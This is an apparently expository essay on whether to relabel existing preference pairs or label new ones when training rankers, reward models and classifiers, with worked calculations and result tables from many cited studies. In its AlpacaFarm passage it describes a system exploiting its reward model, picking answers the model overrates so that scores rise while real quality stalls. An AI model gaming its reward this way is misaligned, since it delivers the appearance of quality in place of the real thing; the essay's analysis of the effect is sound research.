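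Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, aim for fair representation near the top of a ranking. They describe two populations that produce identical pairwise results for six models. In one, 60% of people rank the models from a to f and 40% rank them in reverse. In the other, everyone's favourite is a, b or c. A top three of a, b and c suits the second population well but leaves 40% of the first with only the models they like least. To prevent this, Haghtalab and colleagues limit the share of people who prefer some excluded model to all of the top k. They assume that each person always gives the same answer about the same pair, so a repeat adds nothing. They instead ask each person about many different pairs, and the number of pairs per person grows roughly in proportion to k.

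## Training reward models: a second label or a new pair?

Most of the methods so far rank a fixed list of items. A reward model has to score answers that no judge has seen, often to prompts that were not in the training data. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos note that it has to do more than predict preferences between the annotated items. A label on one pair is therefore useful mainly for improving the model's predictions about other pairs.

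New pairs are also easier to find than when ranking a fixed set of items. Ten items form only 45 pairs, and once all of them have been compared, every question is a repeat. A language model can write eight answers to a prompt, which form 28 pairs, and then do the same for the next prompt. The labels are the expensive part. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) cites a cost of $0.67 for one human preference label, about 600 times the $0.0011 that a label from the language model GPT-4o cost in that study.

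*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) therefore recommends generating more candidate answers per comparison when human labels are scarce, and using the best of them. If people have to pick the best one, extra candidates add labeling work, because a knockout among N candidates takes N − 1 comparisons, or seven for eight candidates. The paper estimates at most log₂ N comparisons, but that is the number of rounds in the knockout.

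### What a new pair teaches about other prompts

Liu and colleagues describe the simplest kind of reward model. A language model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers called features (4,096 of them for LLaMA 7B). The reward model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Training it on preference labels is a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. All prompts share the same weights, so a label on two answers about cooking can change the score of an answer about tax law.

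Repeating a pair measures the same combination of weights again, while a new pair usually measures a different one. If there are fewer distinct pairs than features, some combinations stay unmeasured no matter how often the judges repeat the comparisons.

A simplified case shows how much this matters. Suppose each label measures a score difference directly, with a fresh, normally distributed error, and the feature differences are independent and normally distributed too. With d features and n labels, k on each pair, the average squared error on a new pair is proportional to d / (n − k(d + 1)), provided that the denominator is positive. For 100 features:

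| Labels | Error, one label per pair | Error, two labels per pair | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.503 | 1.020 | 103% |
| 1,000 | 0.111 | 0.125 | 13% |
| 10,000 | 0.0101 | 0.0102 | 1% |

When labels are plentiful, labeling each pair twice instead of adding new pairs lowers accuracy very little, as long as the two labels' errors are independent. If half of the error variance comes from errors that repeat when a pair is relabeled but are independent from pair to pair, the two-label plan's error is 50% higher than the table shows, at any budget.

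The result can reverse for a model flexible enough to fit every training label exactly. One example is a model with 1,000 features and 500 training labels that uses the smallest weights that reproduce all the labels. Errors here are relative to the variance of the true score differences, so a model that always predicts a tie has an error of 1. If the noise in each label has that same variance, the error is 1.50 with one label per pair and 0.92 with two. If the noise variance is a tenth as large, one label per pair is better, at 0.60 compared with 0.77. Second labels can therefore help when labels are few and noisy and nothing stops the model from memorising them.

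### Relabelling in ordinary classification

The same choice arises when people label examples to train a classifier, for instance by naming the object in a photograph. Each example usually has one correct label. Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014), in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, asked whether to spend the next dollar relabeling an example or labeling a new one. One of their schemes asks up to three workers about each example and stops when two agree. If workers are right 75% of the time, this takes an average of 2.4 labels per example and is correct 84% of the time. A budget of 500 labels therefore covers either 500 examples at 75% accuracy or about 210 at 84%.

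Lin and colleagues tested relabelling on 12 real datasets with simulated workers who were right only 55% of the time, and it improved the classifier on five. They then used simulated data to find out why. With 50 features, 500 labels and 75% accuracy, logistic regression did best with one label per example, while decision trees and other more flexible classifiers did better with several. They illustrate the reason with a classifier that has to learn that people over 65 are senior citizens. If it can choose only one age threshold, a few wrong labels hardly move the threshold, but if it can divide the ages into any number of ranges, it may create a separate range for each wrong label. Relabelling also became more useful for logistic regression as the number of features grew.

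Perhaps unexpectedly, larger budgets favoured single labels over relabelling. With decision trees and workers who were 75% accurate, relabelling was better up to about 60,000 labels. At 55% accuracy, single labels overtook it at about 4,000. With very accurate workers, single labels were better at every budget. A classifier with enough examples can learn despite the noise, so a new example then helps more than a cleaner label.

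Lin and colleagues drew new examples at random and relabelled all examples by the same rule. Lin, Mausam and Weld (2016) found in *Re-Active Learning* that traditional methods for choosing informative examples did poorly when relabelling was an option, and proposed new ones. *ActiveLab* (Goh and Mueller, 2023) also chooses between relabelling and new examples one example at a time. It scores a labelled example by a weighted average of three estimates of how likely its current label is to be right: the classifier's prediction, the annotators' votes, and a guess that treats all classes as equally likely. For an unlabelled example, it omits the votes and uses the class the classifier rates most likely in place of the label. Annotators label the lowest-scoring examples next.

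Suppose there are two classes, all three weights are equal, each label is treated as 80% reliable, and the classifier gives its predicted class a 70% probability for each of two examples. The unlabelled example scores (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.60. If the other example has one label that agrees with the classifier, it scores (0.7 + 0.5 + 0.8)/3 = 0.67, so the method chooses the unlabelled example, which has the lower score. If the label disagrees with the classifier, the score is (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.8)/3 = 0.53, and that example gets a second label. The method therefore concentrates repeats on examples whose labels disagree with the classifier.

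Goh and Mueller tested relabelling on data from a robot's sensors, with 500 labelled examples, 1,500 unlabelled ones and batches of 100 labels. At every noise level, ActiveLab, which can relabel examples, did at least as well as a standard method that labelled only new ones. Relabelling appeared vital once more than 20% of labels were wrong. However, the two methods also chose new examples by different rules, so relabelling may not explain the whole difference.

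Forhad and Shi (2026), in *Deep Active Re-Labeling*, studied neural networks on four image datasets, mainly with 30% wrong labels. They kept the total budget fixed and spent part of it on relabelling examples that looked suspicious, either because they lay close to the boundary between classes or because their labels differed from those of similar examples. In one test on handwritten digits, they simulated an annotator who confused particular digits, such as 1 and 7. The accuracy of the trained network was as follows:

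| Rule for relabelling | Round 15 | Round 25 | Round 35 | Round 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, all labels on new examples | 36.5% | 47.9% | 68.5% | 70.1% |
| Random examples | 44.2% | 58.4% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| ActiveLab | 33.9% | 72.8% | 83.9% | 83.7% |
| Forhad and Shi's rule | 47.9% | 68.2% | 81.9% | 84.9% |

At 10% noise, the relabelling rules they compared performed almost alike, because there was little left to correct.

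The gain from relabelling random examples is hard to explain. If a new label replaces the old one and is equally likely to be wrong, random relabelling leaves the share of wrong labels unchanged. Replacement helps only if the selected examples' labels are wrong more often than the annotator's labels usually are. Forhad and Shi omit this condition when they argue that repeated relabelling guarantees fewer errors, and they assume that the same annotator's errors are independent. A majority vote would avoid the problem but require more labels per example.

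Preference labels seem noisy enough for these results to matter. In the HH-RLHF data, researchers and annotators agreed on 63% of pairs. If all disagreement came from independent errors that were equally common on every pair, about 25% of labels would be wrong, more than Goh and Mueller's 20%. But some of the disagreement reflects differences in taste or near-ties. If 45% of judges prefer the second answer, their labels correctly record their preferences, and replacing them with the majority's choice would overstate the preference for the first.

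### The missing experiment on preference data

A direct test would be to train two reward models on the same number of human labels, one with a single label on each of many pairs and the other with several labels on each of fewer pairs. Nobody seems to have published such a test, but the data for it exist. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset with four labels per comparison, two from people with graduate degrees in the subject and two from crowd workers. They trained on one of the four labels, drawn at random to imitate the usual practice, and tested on the majority label. Someone could use the same data to compare training on one label for each of 4,000 pairs with training on all four labels for each of 1,000.

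The closest test with human judges, reported in *Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons* (2021), concerns evaluation rather than training. Judges compared the outputs of two text generators until it was clear which generator was better. Asking one judge about each pair of outputs generally took fewer labels than taking a majority vote of up to seven. When the generators were close in quality and the required certainty was 99%, one judge per pair had no statistically significant advantage over a scheme with at most three. This fits the earlier calculation that new prompts are slightly better than second judgements for estimating an overall win rate. A reward model has to learn much more than one win rate, so spreading labels across prompts may matter more in training.

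An experiment on search engines also favours breadth. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) kept the number of labels fixed and compared labelling one relevant passage for every query with labelling two, three or four passages for fewer queries. The top search results were best with one passage for every query. But the extra labels were on different passages, so they are more like new pairs for the same prompt than repeats.

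Other evidence suggests that label quality can matter more than quantity. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to a smaller starting set barely improved a reward model. After curation, 290,000 pairs were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the previous best open model, which had 70 billion. Human annotators verified fewer than 500,000 pairs from a pool of tens of millions, and an automatic process curated the rest. Checking a label is similar to collecting a second one, but curation also changes much else about a dataset, so these results don't isolate the effect of checking.

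Label noise may also do more harm once a developer uses the reward model to improve an AI system. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which simulated human feedback with language models, flipped 0% to 35% of the training labels at random. It then had a system write several answers to each prompt and keep the one its reward model scored highest. With enough answers to choose from, the system starts picking ones the reward model overrates, so the score rises while real quality stops improving. Label noise caused most of this effect. This is a reason to want cleaner labels, but the experiment didn't test whether second labels or extra pairs would reduce the effect more cheaply.

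### Pairs whose preferred answer is still in doubt

Three methods from 2026 for choosing which pairs to label define a useful pair differently. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, start with a set of prompts that each have two answers, and aim to predict the preferred answer correctly for every pair. The same pair can be labeled any number of times, and each label has its own random error.

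For each pair, the method calculates a confidence interval for the score difference. If the interval lies entirely above or below zero, the preferred answer is clear, however wide the interval is. Otherwise, the pair's "remaining uncertainty" is the interval's half-width minus the size of the estimated difference, which is how much the half-width would have to shrink for the interval to exclude zero. A pair with an estimated difference of 2.0 ± 1.5 needs no more labels. A pair at 0.2 ± 0.6 has a remaining uncertainty of 0.4, so it is labeled first, whereas a rule that chose the widest interval would pick the other pair.

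Zhao and Jun prove that the difference can be large. Suppose there are 100 pairs that share no features, so a label on one gives no information about the others. The score difference is 1 in 99 of them and 0.1 in the last. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the widest-interval rule needs about 100/0.1² = 10,000 labels, because it selects all the pairs almost equally often. Their rule needs about 100 + 1/0.1² = 200. About half of these 200 labels go to the close pair, and nearly all of that half are repeats.

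They also give a more elaborate algorithm, with a proved guarantee, that divides each batch of labels among the pairs in calculated shares. It ends by repeating all the questions from its main rounds. Here too, the repeats are for the sake of the proof, which needs fresh answers because the confidence interval for the final model is valid only if the choice of questions didn't depend on the answers used to fit it.

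The experiment with human labels can't show whether repeats help, because each pair in its dataset, HH-RLHF, has one fixed label, and asking again would return the same answer. Zhao and Jun trained a linear reward model on features from Gemma 2, a small language model, in batches of 50 labels. They compared their simpler rule with random choice, choosing the pair closest to a predicted tie, D-optimal design and two other rules. Over 50 runs, the model trained with their rule predicted held-out preferences most accurately. D-optimal design did well early but then improved slowly, while choosing the pair closest to a tie started slowly and nearly caught up.

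They also used the trained models to pick the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts, with two existing reward models as judges. Their rule did better than all five alternatives at three budgets, but some of the confidence intervals included zero, and its lead over D-optimal design was smaller than over some other rules.

Repeats made up most of the labels only in a simulation of the more elaborate algorithm, which had 100 pairs and up to 20,000 labels. At the full 20,000, at least 99.5% were repeats. The algorithm settled more pairs than any of the five alternatives. Always choosing the closest pair did much worse, because the 40 hard pairs varied in only a few of the 15 feature dimensions and the rule neglected the rest. All the rules could repeat pairs, so the simulation compares how well they distributed repeats and doesn't show how repeats compare with an unlimited supply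 of new pairs.

### Pairs that improve the final system

A reward model can be inaccurate in ways that hardly change how the final system behaves. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, therefore choose pairs by their expected effect on that system. They study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the system on preference labels without a separate reward model. DPO makes preferred answers more likely, relative to rejected ones, than they were before training.

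Han and colleagues' criterion uses two matrices. The first measures how strongly a small error in each of the system's parameters would change its answers, and the second measures how well the chosen comparisons determine those parameters. The best comparisons minimize the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the first matrix times the inverse of the second. Han and colleagues prove that, with enough labels, the gap between the trained system and the best possible one is at most a constant times this trace divided by the number of labels. They also prove a lower bound of the same form for any training method, on average over possible true preferences.

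Suppose there are two parameters, each comparison is equally informative about just one of them, and errors in the first parameter do nine times as much damage. If a share s of the comparisons goes to the first parameter, the trace is proportional to 9/s + 1/(1 − s), which is lowest at s = 0.75, where it equals 16. D-optimal design does not account for the difference in damage and splits the comparisons equally. This gives 20, so it needs 25% more labels to reach the same trace.

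Unlike the criteria in earlier sections, this one leaves out λ, the factor that makes lopsided Bradley–Terry pairs less informative. Han and colleagues assume that scores stay within fixed limits, so λ can change their bounds only by a constant factor. That constant could still matter to someone with a small budget.

The method chooses all the pairs before any labels arrive. The best design depends on the ideal system's parameters, but the method uses the starting system's, which works well if the two are close. In the theory, each comparison is drawn independently from the chosen design, so a pair can repeat by chance. If a pair's first label looks wrong, the method does not send the pair back for a second.

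In a simulation with 200 prompts, 16 candidate answers per prompt and 12 features, the final gap was 4% to 44% smaller than with Dope, an earlier design method that aims at accurate rankings. It was 58% to 61% smaller than with a version of ActiveDPO that chose all its pairs in one batch.

Han and colleagues drew pairs without replacement in their tests with language models, so no pair could be repeated. On film reviews, they used only 175 labels and measured quality with a sentiment classifier. Choosing 175 of 1,000 prompts by their criterion gave better results than taking the first 175, and choosing two of eight answers to each prompt was better than taking any two. They then chose half or 60% of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF and used the existing human labels. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the resulting system's answers beat the dataset's preferred answers more often than those of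 a system trained on arbitrarily chosen pairs. Arbitrary pairs are a weak alternative, so the simulation is the better evidence that this criterion improves on other designs.

### One comparison per prompt

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collects only one comparison per prompt and never repeats it. Thirty language models each answer every prompt. An ensemble of small neural networks predicts each answer's score and how uncertain that prediction is. A rule then selects two answers for a judge to compare. The judge, also a language model, rates each answer for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and prefers the one with the higher average. The networks then retrain on all the labels so far.

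The two new rules are meant to select pairs of answers that differ greatly in quality. DRTS draws two random sets of plausible scores, then pairs the highest-scoring answer in one set with the lowest-scoring answer in the other. DeltaUCB calculates how likely one answer would be to beat another if the first answer's true score were near the top of its plausible range and the second's were near the bottom, then picks the pair with the highest probability.

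Melikidze and colleagues used the resulting labels to fine-tune a language model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows how much each improved on the same starting model. The fine-tuning results are averages over four benchmarks, which cover mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general quality. They tested the reward models on RewardBench 2.

| How the rule chose two answers | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
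|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two probable best answers | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Best and worst of 30, as rated by the judge | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Always the same large and small model | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 |

With 5,000 to 10,000 labels, the new rules produced better fine-tuned models than random choice and several other methods did with 60,000, which is the basis for the finding that a sixth of the data is enough. The reduction was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 labels to match the results of the full original dataset. Random pairs also worked fairly well for them, which Melikidze and colleagues take as a sign that reward models benefit more from variety than from large differences in quality.

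These results seem to contradict both Zhao and Jun's rule and the finding from design theory that lopsided pairs are uninformative. Part of the explanation is that a reward model learns weights on features instead of a separate score for each item. Suppose two answers differ by x in a single feature whose true weight is 1. The Fisher information about the weight is x² × q(1 − q), where the x² appears because a larger difference magnifies the effect of any error in the weight. The information is 0.06 for x = 0.5, 0.20 for x = 1 and 0.28 for x = 4. It peaks at 0.44 for x = 2.4, where the better answer wins 92% of the time. Someone who can generate many answers should therefore often compare fairly different ones, even though the outcome is easy to predict.

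The goals differ too. Zhao and Jun want to predict the preferred answer in every existing pair, including close ones, whereas Melikidze and colleagues want labels they can use to train good behaviour. An AI judge may also distinguish good answers from bad ones more consistently than people do. The experiment therefore shows that one AI label per prompt can be effective with careful selection, but it doesn't test whether a second human label would improve the result.

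### Batches, uncertainty estimates and near-ties

Adaptive rules work best if each answer arrives before the next question, but developers usually send annotators hundreds of pairs at a time. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, explain that this reduces efficiency because the most informative pairs often resemble each other, so answering one makes the others less useful. They therefore choose batches for variety as well as information. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) tried batch sizes from 125 to 1,000 and got better reward models from the smaller ones. Retraining a small reward model on 10,000 labels took a few minutes, far less time than people need to produce the labels.

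Labeling in batches still allows useful repeats, because a second label can come in a later batch. Waiting also saves money, because a third label is needed only if the first two disagree. Goh and Mueller never request two labels on the same example in one batch.

Poor uncertainty estimates are harder to deal with. An overconfident model skips pairs it gets wrong, so retraining on the new labels doesn't correct those mistakes. Selection also puts wrong labels where they do the most harm. Forhad and Shi found that choosing informative examples worked better than random choice when labels were clean but worse when they were moderately noisy. Goh and Mueller recommend scoring each example with a copy of the model that never trained on it, and adjusting the model's confidence to match how often annotators agree.

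Formal confidence intervals are hard to use as a substitute. The one Zhao and Jun use is valid only once there are enough labels to estimate every queried pair's score difference quite precisely. This takes more than seven billion labels for the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, and more than 100,000 even for 15 features. Their simulation uses a simpler estimate of the interval. Developers can protect themselves by labelling some random pairs alongside the selected ones, which also gives them an unbiased check on the reward model.

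Another objection is that near-ties, the pairs with the most uncertain outcomes, may matter least. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model has to do more than pick a winner. A model that finds the best of three answers but can't order the other two has missed something about quality. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) recommends clear pairs, because reward models trained on more ambiguous labels made worse choices in its simulations. But those simulations made all the labels noisier, so they don't show that a few close pairs among many clear ones would do harm.

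The objection is strong when applied to repeats. Suppose the loss from picking the worse of two answers is the difference between their scores, d. Collecting two more labels and taking the majority vote of all three reduces the expected loss by d × q(1 − q)(2q − 1), where q is the chance that one label is right.

| Score difference | Chance that one label is right | Expected cost, one label | Expected cost, three labels | Saving |
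|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.269 | 0.178 | 0.091 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.238 | 0.078 | 0.160 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.142 | 0.020 | 0.123 |

By this measure, second and third labels are about a hundred times more useful on a pair with a difference of 2 than on a near-tie. They help by correcting occasional mistakes about answers that clearly differ. Nobody knows the true differences in advance, but a label is more likely to be a mistake of this kind if a well-calibrated reward model confidently disagrees with it. If the model is unsure and judges are split, another label on the same pair will usually help little, unless there is reason to suspect a large difference that most judges have overlooked.
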